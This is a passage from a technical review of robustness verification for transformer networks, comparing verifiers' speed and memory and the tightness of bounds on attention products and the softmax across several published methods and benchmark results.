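| Faith, seconds | 4 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 10.9 | 12.6 | 15.4 |
| Speedup | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

Certification takes about four times as long with six layers as with one. The mixed scheme's running time should grow roughly linearly with depth, because each backward pass stops at the nearest attention output and each extra layer therefore adds about the same amount of work. In pure backward propagation, the passes get longer as the network gets deeper, so the total work grows with the square of the depth.

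Without merging, DeepT's running time grows at least quadratically with depth because the number of noise symbols increases as the network gets deeper. If DeepT merges symbols to keep their number under a fixed limit, each layer takes about the same time and the total grows linearly, but precision falls with depth.

Widening the network adds more computation than deepening it. To multiply a zonotope by one of the projection matrices in attention, the verifier needs about $n w^2 m$ multiplications for $n$ tokens, width $w$ and $m$ symbols. With 14,000 symbols, a number chosen only for illustration, 20 tokens of width 128 require 4.6 billion multiplications. At the width of BERT-base, 768, 128 tokens require about a trillion, or 230 times as many.

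### What faster code can gain

Linear bounds treat positive and negative weights differently, so the PyTorch code splits each weight matrix into a positive and a negative part, puts zeros in place of the missing weights, and reads both parts from the GPU's main memory. Faith reads the original matrix once and separates positive from negative weights in the GPU's fast registers. It also loads the lower and upper bounds together, because each calculation needs both.

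Faith also speeds up the sums needed to compute norms, which the verifier uses to turn linear bounds into numbers. One thread needs 32 steps to add up 32 coefficients. Faith spreads them over 32 threads that exchange partial sums directly, which takes five steps.

Feng and colleagues report that bounding a ReLU became 141 times faster on average, bounding tanh 138 times and bounding a dot product 26.5 times. The complete verifier became only 2.1 to 3.4 times faster, 2.6 on average. These three operations had taken about 70% of the running time, with dot products alone taking about 45%. Even if all three took no time, the verifier would be only 3.3 times faster unless the remaining 30% also sped up.

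The speedup also tends to be smaller on larger problems. On the A100, it averaged 2.5x on SST, where sentences average 25 tokens, and 2.2x on Yelp, where they average 98. For matrix multiplication alone, it fell from 5.5x on sentences of up to 32 words to 3.9x on sentences of 64 and 128 words. Feng and colleagues explain that long sentences already keep the GPU busy, so it has less idle capacity.

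Faith computes the same bounds as the original code, so the certified radii do not change. It also has only a limited effect on the depth that can be verified. A verifier that is 2.6 times faster can handle 2.6 times as many layers in the same time if time grows linearly with the number of layers, but only 1.6 times as many if it grows quadratically. Faith barely changes how time grows with depth. From one layer to six, the time rises by a factor of 4.1 in PyTorch and 3.9 in Faith.

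Feng and colleagues conclude that verification is now practical because Faith takes only around ten seconds on a 25-token sentence. That may be true for checking a small classifier before release. But running such a classifier on one sentence takes milliseconds, so checking every input during use would still make it thousands of times slower.

### Memory

At four bytes for each coefficient, a zonotope for one activation, meaning the full set of values at one point in the network, needs

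$$\text{tokens}\times\text{width}\times\text{symbols}\times4\ \text{bytes}.$$

With the same illustrative 14,000 symbols, 20 tokens of width 128 need 143 MB, and 128 tokens of width 768 need 5.5 GB. The table compares these figures with those for other objects a verifier may have to store. The smaller network has four attention heads and the larger one has twelve.

| Object | 20 tokens, width 128 | 128 tokens, width 768 |
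|---|---|---|
| Forward linear bounds, one perturbed word | 2.6 MB | 0.6 GB |
| Zonotope for one activation | 143 MB | 5.5 GB |
| Zonotope for all attention scores in a layer | 90 MB | 11 GB |

The figures for forward linear bounds assume two coefficients per value for each coordinate of the perturbed word.

Attention scores matter most for long inputs because every token has a score with every other, so their number grows with the square of the sentence length. DeepT's softmax also needs the differences between scores. For 128 tokens, one row in one head has 16,256 differences, and their coefficients take 0.9 GB. Processing the rows one at a time and discarding the differences along the way lowers peak memory but not the total work.

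A verifier must also hold several activations in memory at once. It keeps the layer's input for the residual connection until attention has finished, and it holds the queries, keys and values together. According to the instructions for Bonaert and colleagues' *DeepT* code, experiments that use only DeepT-Fast and CROWN-BaF need a graphics card with at least 11 GB of memory, and the full set needs 24 GB.

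For large networks, the figure of 5.5 GB is too optimistic. Merging leaves at least one symbol per value, and an activation with 128 tokens and width 768 has 98,304 values, seven times the supposed limit of 14,000. Once the next attention layer has mixed all the positions, almost every value may depend on almost every symbol, and the coefficients of the new symbols alone take

$$98{,}304^2\times4\ \text{bytes}\approx38.7\ \text{GB}.$$

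For 20 tokens of width 128, the same calculation gives only 26 MB. This part of the memory grows with the square of the sentence length and the square of the width, however few old symbols the verifier keeps. In pure backward propagation, memory grows the same way when the verifier bounds all the values of an activation together, because each value needs a coefficient for every value in an earlier activation. The verifier can bound them in smaller groups, which saves memory but gives the graphics card less to do in parallel.

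A zonotope verifier could avoid quadratic memory use by storing the merged part as intervals, with one number per value. Each linear step would then have to enclose that part in new intervals, which would lose precision, and the loss would grow with every layer.

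## How much do better bounds on the products in attention gain?

Products are the most numerous nonlinear steps in a transformer. For a 32-word sentence, one attention layer of width 256 multiplies two varying numbers up to 524,288 times. Half of these products are between queries and keys, and half between softmax weights and values. Shi and colleagues bound each product with one plane below it and one above, chosen to make the mean gap as small as possible. Two lower planes and two upper planes achieve this minimum, and later methods gain precision by choosing between the two or mixing them.

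### Why the smallest mean gap can be the wrong target

Let $x$ and $y$ range over $[-1,1]$. The two upper planes for $xy$ are $x-y+1$ and $-x+y+1$, and each lies above $xy$ by 1 on average. At the corner $(1,-1)$, where the product is $-1$, the first plane gives 3 and the second gives $-1$. At $(-1,1)$, the two values are swapped.

Which plane is better depends on what the verifier has to prove. The table shows three margins that are always at least 1. In each, $xy$ has a minus sign, so the verifier replaces it with an upper plane. The last column uses the plane halfway between the two upper planes, which is the constant 1.

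| Margin | True minimum | Bound with $x-y+1$ | Bound with $-x+y+1$ | Bound with $1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4-xy-2x+2y$ | $1$ | $-3$ | $1$ | $-1$ |
| $4-xy+2x-2y$ | $1$ | $1$ | $-3$ | $-1$ |
| $2-xy$ | $1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | $1$ |

Each plane proves one margin positive and fails on the other two, although all three planes have the same mean gap. The halfway plane proves a margin that neither original plane can, so picking the better of the two is not always enough.

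Huang and colleagues argue that the important gap is the one at the input with the smallest true margin. Finding that input is intractable, so their verifier tunes the planes for each proof.

### Two families of adjustable planes

One family interpolates between the known planes. A parameter $\alpha$ between $-1$ and $1$ sets the mix, and in the example the upper planes become

$$xy\ \le\ 1-\alpha(x-y).$$

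The values $\alpha=-1$ and $\alpha=1$ give the two original planes, and $\alpha=0$ gives the plane halfway between them. Any mixture of valid upper planes is also a valid upper plane. Because the mean gap is linear in the plane, every mixture has the same minimal mean gap as the original two.

The other family starts from a curved bound. Let $m_x$ and $\epsilon_x$ be the midpoint and half-width of the range of $x$, and $m_y$ and $\epsilon_y$ those of $y$. Huang and colleagues prove that, among concave quadratic functions above the product,

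$$U(x,y)=xy-\frac{\epsilon_y}{2\epsilon_x}(x-m_x)^2-\frac{\epsilon_x}{2\epsilon_y}(y-m_y)^2+\epsilon_x\epsilon_y$$

has the smallest mean gap, $\tfrac23\epsilon_x\epsilon_y$, compared with $\epsilon_x\epsilon_y$ for the best planes. Linear bound propagation cannot use a curved bound directly. But a tangent plane to a concave function lies above it everywhere, so every tangent to $U$ is a valid upper plane, and the verifier can tune the point where it touches.

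The better mean gap does not carry over to the tangents. In the example, $U=1-\tfrac12(x-y)^2$, and the tangent at a point where $x-y=d$ is

$$1-d(x-y)+\tfrac12d^2.$$

For $d$ between $-1$ and $1$, this tangent plane is the interpolated plane with $\alpha=d$, raised by $\tfrac12d^2$. Steeper tangents lie on or above one of the two original planes throughout the box. Any product can be shifted and rescaled into this example, so for every tangent there is an interpolated plane at least as tight. The tangent family does not include the original planes, and its closest plane to $x-y+1$ with the same slope is $x-y+1.5$.

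The verifier tunes the parameters by gradient descent. The lower bound on the margin is differentiable in every $\alpha$, so the verifier can compute how a small change to each plane would affect the bound. If every product in the 32-word example has one parameter for its upper plane and one for its lower plane, a single layer has about a million parameters. Each gradient step also requires another pass of bound propagation.

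### What the tuning gains at up to three layers

Huang and colleagues tested both families on the Yelp and SST networks whose baseline radii appear above. The table gives average certified $\ell_2$ radii. A method wins a case if it certifies a strictly larger radius than both other methods.

| Data and layers | Fixed planes | Tangents | Interpolation | Gain from interpolation | Wins for interpolation |
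|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 0.3065 | 0.3179 | 0.3232 | 5.4% | 31 of 60 |
| Yelp, 2 | 0.2109 | 0.2108 | 0.2213 | 4.9% | 56 of 60 |
| Yelp, 3 | 0.1300 | 0.1356 | 0.1415 | 8.8% | 58 of 60 |
| SST, 1 | 0.4657 | 0.4306 | 0.4680 | 0.5% | 17 of 50 |
| SST, 2 | 0.3291 | 0.3351 | 0.3362 | 2.2% | 45 of 50 |
| SST, 3 | 0.2706 | 0.2728 | 0.2786 | 3.0% | 44 of 50 |

Interpolation gives a consistent but small increase in the average radius, between 0.3% and 10% across all three norms. On Yelp, going from one layer to three reduces the radius by 58% with fixed planes and still by 56% with interpolation.

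On average, the tangents do worse than interpolation in every setting, as expected from the algebra, and worse than the fixed planes on the one-layer SST network. They still do better in some individual cases, mostly at one layer. This may be because gradient descent settles on poor values of $\alpha$, or because a plane that is tighter over the box of $x$ and $y$ can give a looser result once the verifier replaces $x$ and $y$ with their own linear bounds.

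The paper describes its success rate in two ways. In the introduction, Huang and colleagues write that their approach verifies 85% of the instances that existing methods cannot verify. In the results, they write that it does better than the baseline in more than 85% of cases. The second claim is much weaker, since a radius that is 1% larger counts as doing better. It also matches the win counts. Over all 18 combinations of dataset, depth and norm, one of the two new methods wins 849 of 990 cases, or 86%. (The counts contain at least one misprint, because interpolation is credited with 54 wins among the 50 cases for two-layer SST in $\ell_1$.)

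On three-layer networks, the tuned verifiers take up to 100 seconds to check one word at one radius, compared with 21 seconds for the fixed planes. Finding one certified radius can therefore take 25 minutes instead of five.

Huang and colleagues expect a greater advantage on larger networks. As evidence, they ran a test on the three-layer networks in which the verifier minimizes the total width of the computed ranges instead of maximizing the margin. The tuned ranges become narrower relative to those from the fixed planes with each attention layer. The test uses an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.3, larger than the average radius that any of the methods certifies on these networks, so it measures tightness at a radius where most proofs would fail.

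### BuFFeT: the same planes, written with a ReLU

Liu and colleagues reached the interpolated planes by another route and tested them on deeper networks. Their method, BuFFeT, starts from the observation that the smaller of the two upper planes, $\min(U_1,U_2)$, is a tighter bound than either plane alone. This bound has a crease and is no longer linear. Keeping both pieces for every product would multiply the number of combinations at each step, so the running time would grow exponentially. But the minimum can be written with a ReLU:

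$$\min(U_1,U_2)=U_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(U_1-U_2).$$

Verifiers for ordinary networks already have linear bounds for ReLU. Because the ReLU is subtracted here, an upper bound on the product needs only a line below it, and any line $\alpha z$ with $0\le\alpha\le1$ lies below $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Substituting this line gives

$$xy\ \le\ U_1-\alpha(U_1-U_2)=(1-\alpha)U_1+\alpha U_2.$$

This is interpolation again. An upper plane with parameter $\alpha_H$ in Huang and colleagues' paper has $\alpha=(1+\alpha_H)/2$ in BuFFeT, and the lower planes correspond in the same way. The two papers therefore have the same bounds available, but they choose $\alpha$ differently and test different things.

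BuFFeT has two ways to choose $\alpha$. The rule-based version, r-BuFFeT, borrows the standard rule for ReLU. It computes the range $[l,u]$ of $U_1-U_2$, then sets $\alpha=0$ if $|l|>u$ and $\alpha=1$ if $u>|l|$. If the verifier computes this range from the same intervals for $x$ and $y$ that define the planes, the range is always $[-w,w]$, where $w$ is the product of the two interval lengths, so neither condition holds. In the example, $U_1-U_2$ is $2x-2y$, which ranges over $[-4,4]$. The rule determines $\alpha$ only if the verifier computes a tighter, asymmetric range, for instance from the linear bounds on the embeddings. The implementation presumably does something like this, since r-BuFFeT certifies different radii from the baseline.

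The optimized version, o-BuFFeT, tunes every $\alpha$ with the gradient-based optimizer Adam. It minimizes $\log(1+e^{-\delta})$, where $\delta$ is the computed lower bound on the margin, and stops as soon as $\delta$ is positive.

### Six layers and TinyBERT

Liu and colleagues compared both versions with CROWN-BaF, the mixed scheme from 2020, on ten networks. The networks were transformers of four different depths and TinyBERT, each trained separately on SST and Yelp. They ran 140 tasks on each network, 1,400 in total, each with one perturbed word and the $\ell_1$ norm.

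With one layer, the methods certify similar radii on SST, and BuFFeT certifies slightly larger ones on Yelp. With six layers, the certified radius is up to 1.8 times the baseline's with the rule and up to 3.6 times with optimization. On TinyBERT, the largest gain is about 2.7 times on both datasets. The median radius also improves with six layers, but by less than these maximum gains.

The gains are larger than those of Huang and colleagues partly because they are best cases rather than averages and come from deeper networks. The baseline may also matter, because in a deep network the mixed scheme probably starts from looser bounds than their full backward propagation, which leaves more room for improvement.

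A small experiment in the appendix gives an average instead. On the three-layer SST network at a fixed radius, 100 steps of optimization raised the lower bound on the margin by 0.46%. Replacing the softmax bounds while keeping the fixed planes raised it by 1.18%, and doing both raised it by 1.61%. Gains in margin at a fixed radius don't translate directly into gains in radius, because at a small radius every method's bound is close to the margin of the original sentence. Still, on this network the softmax bounds were a larger removable source of error than the products.

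The rule does worse than the baseline in a few cases, on the six-layer Yelp network and on TinyBERT, and optimization does worse once, on the three-layer Yelp network. A perfect optimizer would never do worse, since $\alpha=0$ reproduces the baseline's planes, but the search can start from random values. In one run that Liu and colleagues traced, the margin became positive after about 100 steps but took about 600 to exceed the baseline's. In another, where the baseline failed, the proof succeeded after about 800 steps. Liu and colleagues suggest starting from the baseline's planes in future work, and Huang and colleagues already start close to them.

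The average times in seconds, on two NVIDIA A6000 graphics cards, were:

| Data and network | Baseline | r-BuFFeT | o-BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 |
| SST, 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.72 |
| SST, 6 layers | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 |
| SST, TinyBERT | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 |
| Yelp, 6 layers | 8.05 | 9.43 | 673.42 |
| Yelp, TinyBERT | 2.29 | 3.34 | 175.38 |

The rule adds 10% to 70% to the running time, a small overhead for the improvement where it works. Optimization takes 34 to 97 times as long as the baseline, or 16 minutes for the six-layer SST network. Liu and colleagues conclude that the method should scale because this ratio does not grow with depth. But the baseline's running time increases 190-fold from one layer to six on SST, so optimization soon becomes impractical as networks get deeper. Feng and colleagues measured only a fourfold increase on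 narrower networks.

Neither paper tests DeepT. Huang and colleagues discuss it but compare only with linear bounds, and the additional comparison in Liu and colleagues' appendix concerns the softmax. The results show that tuned planes improve on fixed ones, but not whether they certify more than a zonotope does. BuFFeT's best case of 3.6 is well below DeepT's reported average gain of 28. The networks differ too much to rank the methods by these two numbers, but the numbers give no reason to assume that tuned planes now outperform DeepT. Tuning is also limited, because every choice of $\alpha$ gives a plane in the same interpolated family.

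### Splitting the ranges instead

The interpolation predates 2026. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024), Shi, Jin and colleagues mixed the same two pairs of planes and tuned the mixture by its effect on the final bound. They added this to α,β-CROWN, which until then had no tunable bounds for products. α,β-CROWN is a leading general-purpose verifier that uses the linear bound propagation of Xu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues cite the 2024 paper only as an example of branch and bound.

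GenBaB is a branch-and-bound method. When a proof fails, it splits the range of one neuron in two and tries to prove the property separately on each part. If both proofs succeed, the property holds for the whole region, and if one fails, GenBaB splits again. Earlier verifiers mostly split ReLU inputs at zero, which makes the ReLU linear on each side. A product stays nonlinear after any split, but the planes that bound it become tighter. Splitting $x\in[-1,1]$ at zero reduces the mean gap for $xy$ from 1 to 0.5. Each further round of splits can double the number of parts, so the choice of what to split matters a great deal.

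GenBaB estimates the benefit of each candidate split by recomputing only the planes that the split directly affects and then reusing linear bounds stored during the first attempt. It looks up the splitting point in a table that lists, for each combination of ranges, the point that leaves the smallest total gap. Computing this table took about 12 minutes for a vision transformer, and its entries for products occupy 800 MB.

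The tests used small vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them like words. The images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, and each pixel value could change by up to 1/255. Shi, Jin and colleagues removed every image that plain CROWN could certify and every image on which an attack succeeded. They gave GenBaB 300 seconds for each of the rest. The table shows the number of images certified.

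| Layers and heads | Images left | DeepT | Tuned bounds, no splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | GenBaB, splitting all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 and 6 | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 and 3 | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 and 6 | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

Tuning alone certifies 22 of the 300 difficult images. Splitting ReLUs raises this to 235, and allowing splits at products, exponentials and all other nonlinear steps adds only seven more. On these networks, most of the recoverable precision therefore came from splitting the feed-forward part. The bounds on the products could still be loose, because splitting is poorly suited to tightening them. Splitting a ReLU removes its error completely, but splitting one of many thousands of products removes only part of a small error, even if the errors of all the products add up to a lot.

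DeepT's two successes come from a selection that excluded every image plain CROWN could certify, so they don't measure how many images DeepT certifies overall. They show that DeepT rarely succeeds where CROWN fails, at least for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, where its Multi-norm Zonotope reduces to a classical zonotope. This fits the remark by Huang and colleagues that DeepT is no more precise than full backward propagation.

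Shi, Jin and colleagues also ran their verifier, GenBaB, on three single-layer attention networks from *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, using 500 images of handwritten digits. On the two smaller networks, tuned bounds without splitting certified 444 and 388 images, compared with 406 and 358 for that paper's softmax method. On the largest network, tuned bounds certified 176 images, fewer than the softmax method's 206. GenBaB certified 232 of the images on that network, less than half of the 482 on which attacks had failed.

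## How much do better bounds on the softmax gain?

In a small appendix experiment by Liu and colleagues, new softmax bounds raised the margin more than twice as much as tuning the product planes did. Softmax bounds have room to improve because most transformer verifiers approximate the softmax in several steps, and each step starts from the loose result of the one before. Newer methods bound the softmax in a single step, and one of them computes its exact minimum and maximum when the scores vary independently.

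### What the separate steps lose

In the earlier example, two scores $s_1$ and $s_2$ each range over $[-1,1]$, and the true first weight lies between 0.119 and 0.881. This weight is $1/(1+e^d)$, where $d=s_2-s_1$ lies in $[-2,2]$.

For an upper bound on this weight, the verifier puts a line below $e^d$. The cap that keeps this line from going below zero places the tangent at $d=-1$, which gives $e^{-1}(d+2)$. At $d=2$ this line gives 1.47, while the exponential is 7.39. The verifier then draws a line above the reciprocal for denominators between 1 and 8.39. Putting the two lines together gives

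$$w_1\le 1-0.044\,(d+2).$$

At $d=2$ the bound is 0.825, although the true weight is 0.119. For every $d$ below 0.72, about two thirds of the range, the bound is looser than the constant bound 0.881, which does not vary with the scores.

### Curved bounds and their tangents

Wei, Wu and colleagues derived tighter bounds in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* by postponing the linear approximation. Let $d_j=s_j-s_1$, and let $D=1+\sum_{j\ge2}e^{d_j}$ be the denominator of the first weight. Let $p_{\min}$ and $p_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest weights that the ranges of the differences $d_j$ allow.

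Their exponential-reciprocal (ER) bounds are

$$\frac{1}{\overline D}\ \le\ w_1\ \le\ p_{\max}+p_{\min}-p_{\max}\,p_{\min}\,D,$$

where $\overline D$ replaces each exponential in $D$ by the line through its endpoints. The upper bound keeps the exponentials as they are, so the computed denominator cannot reach zero and the tangent needs no cap.

The log-sum-exp (LSE) bounds use the form $w_1=\exp(-\log D)$. The function $\log D$ is convex, so only the outer exponential needs a line above it:

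$$w_1\ \le\ p_{\min}+(p_{\max}-p_{\min})\,\frac{\log D_{\max}-\log D}{\log D_{\max}-\log D_{\min}},\qquad D_{\max}=\frac1{p_{\min}},\quad D_{\min}=\frac1{p_{\max}}.$$

For two keys, the matching lower bound is $p_{\max}^{1-\theta}p_{\min}^{\theta}$, where $\theta$ rises from 0 to 1 as $d$ crosses its range.

For more keys, there are two lower bounds, LSE and LSE\*. LSE bounds the exponential of each score from above with a straight line. LSE\* does the same after subtracting the score whose range has the highest midpoint. The subtraction makes the remaining scores mostly negative, where the exponential is flatter, but it also widens their ranges.

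In the example with two scores, the bounds at $d=0$, where the true weight is 0.5, are:

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Separate linear steps | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| ER | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| LSE | 0.324 | 0.665 |

Wei and colleagues prove that the ER bounds are at least as tight as those from the separate steps, and that the LSE upper bound is at least as tight as the ER upper bound. Their proof that the LSE lower bound is at least as tight as the ER lower bound covers only the case of two keys.

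Linear bound propagation requires planes, so the verifier uses the tangents to these curved bounds at the midpoint of the score ranges. It therefore approximates the softmax by a plane only once, after combining all the steps. In the example, the tangent to the LSE upper bound is $0.665-0.190d$. At $d=2$ it gives 0.284, compared with 0.825 for the old bound, but at $d=-2$ it gives 1.046, slightly worse than the old bound of 1.

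In a test on random scores that varied by $\pm1$, when the weight was small, the upper bound from separate steps had an average gap at least ten times that of the constant bound with 16 keys, and more than 100 times with 128 keys. When the scores varied by only $\pm0.2$, the separate steps already improved on the constant bound. The LSE upper bound had about half the average gap of the ER bound across all numbers of keys tested. There was less room to improve the lower bounds, and for a weight that was usually above 0.9, LSE\* was no better than ER.

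### Certified shares on digits and on SST

Wei and colleagues tested the tangent planes on the three digit-recognition networks from the GenBaB comparison above and on one sentiment classifier trained on SST-2, the two-class version of SST. The perturbations are $\ell_\infty$ changes to the pixels, whose values are scaled to $[0,1]$, or to the embeddings. The table shows the percentage of test cases certified.

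| Network | Radius | Separate steps | ER | LSE | LSE\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small | 5/256 | 67.8 | 79.2 | 73.8 | 81.2 |
| Digits, medium | 5/256 | 30.0 | 62.4 | 69.2 | 71.6 |
| Digits, large | 5/256 | 13.0 | 29.4 | 29.6 | 41.2 |
| SST-2 | 0.08 | 51.4 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 52.4 |
| SST-2 | 0.16 | 26.4 | 26.8 | 28.2 | 27.2 |

On the medium and large digit networks, the better bounds more than double the share of cases certified. On SST-2, the largest gain at any radius is 2.2 percentage points. No single bound is best everywhere, but a verifier can run several and keep the best result. Over all 4,500 digit cases, the four methods together certify 2,628, compared with 2,572 for LSE\* alone.

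These networks are a weak test of attention over a sentence. The small digit network attends over two positions and the other digit networks over four. The SST-2 model joins 50 word embeddings into one vector, compresses it to 16 numbers and splits those into two positions. Its attention therefore never relates one word to another, and each softmax has only two inputs.

### GaLileo: one plane for all the scores

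GaLileo also bounds each softmax weight in a single step. It builds its bounding planes around two opposite corners of the box of possible scores, one where the weight is smallest and one where it is largest. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the method, tested it on ordinary text transformers of up to twelve layers.

The lower plane passes through the softmax at the corner $s^-$ where the weight $w$ is smallest:

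$$w(s)\ \ge\ w(s^-)+\sum_j a_j\,|s_j-s_j^-|.$$

The verifier computes $a_j$ from the edge of the box along which only score $j$ changes. It sets $a_j$ to the smaller of the slope at the corner and the average slope along the edge. It computes the upper plane in the same way from the opposite corner. Because the verifier treats each score separately, the number of cases doesn't grow exponentially with sentence length.

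As printed, these formulas do not always give a valid bound. Suppose $s_1$ lies in $[0,2]$ and $s_2$ in $[-1,1]$. The first weight has its minimum, 0.269, at $(0,1)$. The slope there is 0.197 in both directions, and the average slope along either edge is 0.231, so both coefficients are 0.197. At the opposite corner, $(2,-1)$, the lower bound is $0.269+4\times0.197\approx1.055$, which exceeds the true weight of 0.953. The paper's more general theorem, which takes the smallest slope along each edge, gives the same bound here.

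The error arises because the softmax flattens as a weight approaches 1. Once one score has raised the weight, the other can raise it less, but the plane adds both increases in full. The printed proof relies on the function increasing in every input, which does not rule out this error. Zhang and colleagues put a separate proof for the softmax slopes in an appendix, and Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, note that the original code is not public. If the experiments used the printed formulas, some of the reported radii may be too large.

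The table shows average certified $\ell_2$ radii for networks of width 128. The last two columns come from a separate experiment on Yelp, in which Zhang and colleagues used their softmax bounds in a zonotope verifier.

| Data and layers | CROWN-BaF | GaLileo | DeepT | GaLileo with zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 3 | 0.328 | 0.337 | – | – |
| SST, 6 | 0.083 | 0.111 | – | – |
| SST, 12 | 0.0037 | 0.0047 | – | – |
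| Yelp, 3 | 0.137 | 0.181 | 0.194 | 0.216 |
| Yelp, 6 | 0.0056 | 0.0081 | 0.088 | 0.078 |
| Yelp, 12 | – | – | 0.025 | 0.068 |

Across four widths and three norms, GaLileo's radii on SST are up to 9% larger than the baseline's at three layers, and 16% to 38% larger at six and twelve. On six-layer Yelp networks they are 1.45 to 2.91 times as large, though the abstract gives a maximum of 3.24. The two methods have similar running times. GaLileo's SST radius in the table still falls by a factor of about 70 from three layers to twelve, compared with about 90 for the baseline.

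The zonotope version of GaLileo takes roughly half as long as DeepT. It certifies larger radii at three and twelve layers but smaller ones at six layers in $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mixed result to the parallel planes that zonotopes require.

The difference between the columns is larger. On the six-layer Yelp network, DeepT's radius is 16 times that of CROWN-BaF and 11 times that of GaLileo with linear bounds. The stated settings suggest that both experiments used the same networks, though perhaps different sentences. If so, switching from the mixed linear scheme to zonotopes gained far more than improving the softmax bound within that scheme. These ratios also make DeepT's reported average factor of 28 easier to believe for deep networks.

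### Vertex-Softmax: the exact extremes over a box of scores

Planes are useful for carrying a bound further back through the network. If the verifier instead stops at the scores and keeps only their intervals, it can solve the remaining softmax problem exactly. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi consider fixed values $c_1,\dots,c_n$ and scores $s_j\in[l_j,u_j]$ that vary independently. With $y_j=e^{s_j}$, the attention output is a weighted average:

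$$R(y)=\frac{\sum_j c_jy_j}{\sum_j y_j},\qquad y_j\in[e^{l_j},e^{u_j}].$$

The proof that its maximum is easy to find has two steps.

1. Fix every $y_j$ except $y_i$. The derivative of $R$ with respect to $y_i$ has the sign of $\sum_{j\ne i}(c_i-c_j)y_j$, which does not depend on $y_i$. Moving $y_i$ to one end of its range therefore never lowers $R$. Doing this for each key in turn leads to a vertex, or corner, of the box, so some vertex attains the maximum.

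2. Let $\rho$ be the maximum. Then $\sum_j(c_j-\rho)y_j\le0$ everywhere in the box, with equality at the maximum. To make this sum as large as possible, every key with $c_j>\rho$ must be at its upper end and every key with $c_j<\rho$ at its lower end. Keys with $c_j=\rho$ can be at either end.

After sorting the keys by value, only the cutoff between keys set to their upper ends and keys set to their lower ends is unknown, so the verifier checks $n+1$ candidates instead of $2^n$ corners. For 32 keys, that is 33 instead of 4.3 billion. With running sums, sorting takes most of the time, so the total is $O(n\log n)$. The minimum works the same way with the ends swapped. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) had already moved the unknown average inside the sum in this way to build a convex relaxation of the softmax.

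As an example, let three keys have values 10, 5 and 0, and let each score range over $[0,\ln2]$, so that its exponential ranges over $[1,2]$. The four candidates for the maximum are:

| Keys at their upper end | Exponentials | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | $15/3=5$ |
| 10 | 2, 1, 1 | $25/4=6.25$ |
| 10 and 5 | 2, 2, 1 | $30/5=6$ |
| All | 2, 2, 2 | $30/6=5$ |

The maximum is 6.25. Each weight can range from 0.2 to 0.5, so bounding the weights separately gives an upper bound of $10\times0.5+5\times0.5=7.5$. Requiring them to add up to 1 lowers the bound to 6.5, which is still too high because no scores in the box produce the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 needed to reach it.

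### Certified rates and times

To certify a whole network, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's verifier, Vertex-CROWN, uses CROWN to find the score intervals and how each value affects the margin. It replaces these effects with lower bounds, which is sound because softmax weights are never negative, and then solves each row exactly.

The trained models classify images, and each has a single attention block. For models that distinguish the digits 0 and 1, with pixel changes of up to 0.03 and 16 patches per image, better softmax bounds raise the share of correctly classified images that the verifier certifies from 20.3% with plain CROWN to 77.8%. With 49 patches, the share rises from 46.5% to 92.5%. With all ten digits and pixel changes of up to 0.02, it rises only from 3.3% to 12.9%.

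Models with a feed-forward part after attention gain less. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, keeping the better of the CROWN and Vertex-CROWN bounds certifies 14.0% of all test images at radius 0.02, compared with 5.6% for CROWN alone. In a similar model for digits, the combination takes 1.13 seconds per image instead of 0.11. Almost all the extra time is spent computing the score, value and later-layer bounds, while sorting takes about 0.02% of the total.

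The comparison with stronger verifiers uses small synthetic attention blocks and one trained digit model with a residual connection. α-CROWN tunes the slopes of the linear bounds, and branch and bound is limited to 600 seconds per case. The table shows the percentage of cases certified.

| Model | Radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | Branch and bound | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 keys, width 16 | 0.05 | 12.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 62.5 |
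| 4 keys, width 32 | 0.03 | 8.3 | 25.0 | 29.2 | 50.0 |
| 6 keys, width 16 | 0.03 | – | 58.3 | – | 59.1 |
| Residual model | 0.03 | 31.3 | 41.0 | – | 33.7 |
| Residual model | 0.05 | 0.0 | 6.7 | – | 16.3 |

Vertex-CROWN takes 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per case, α-CROWN 1.5 to 3.7 seconds, and branch and bound 268 to 395 seconds on average. The first two rows cover only 24 cases each, so the difference between 62.5% and 50.0% is three cases (15 versus 12). Branch and bound could in principle certify more with a longer time limit.

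None of these models has layer normalization or a second attention layer. The method could do worse on deeper models because it returns a number instead of a linear function of the scores. The backward pass therefore ends at the softmax, and errors from earlier layers can no longer cancel against later ones. α-CROWN continues the backward pass through the softmax, which may explain its advantage on the residual model at the smaller radius.

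### What score intervals leave out

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that their bound is the tightest obtainable from score intervals alone. A method that uses only the values and the intervals must cover every combination of scores in the box, including the corner that attains the maximum. In the example with three keys, any upper bound below 6.25 would be wrong at that corner.

A verifier with more information can still compute tighter bounds. If the three scores in the example always rise and fall together, the weights stay equal and the average is always 5. DeepT's score differences capture this relationship, which is lost in the intervals. The exact bound also fixes each value at its worst level, even if that level cannot occur together with the worst scores, and it computes the worst case separately for each query position, although all positions share one input.

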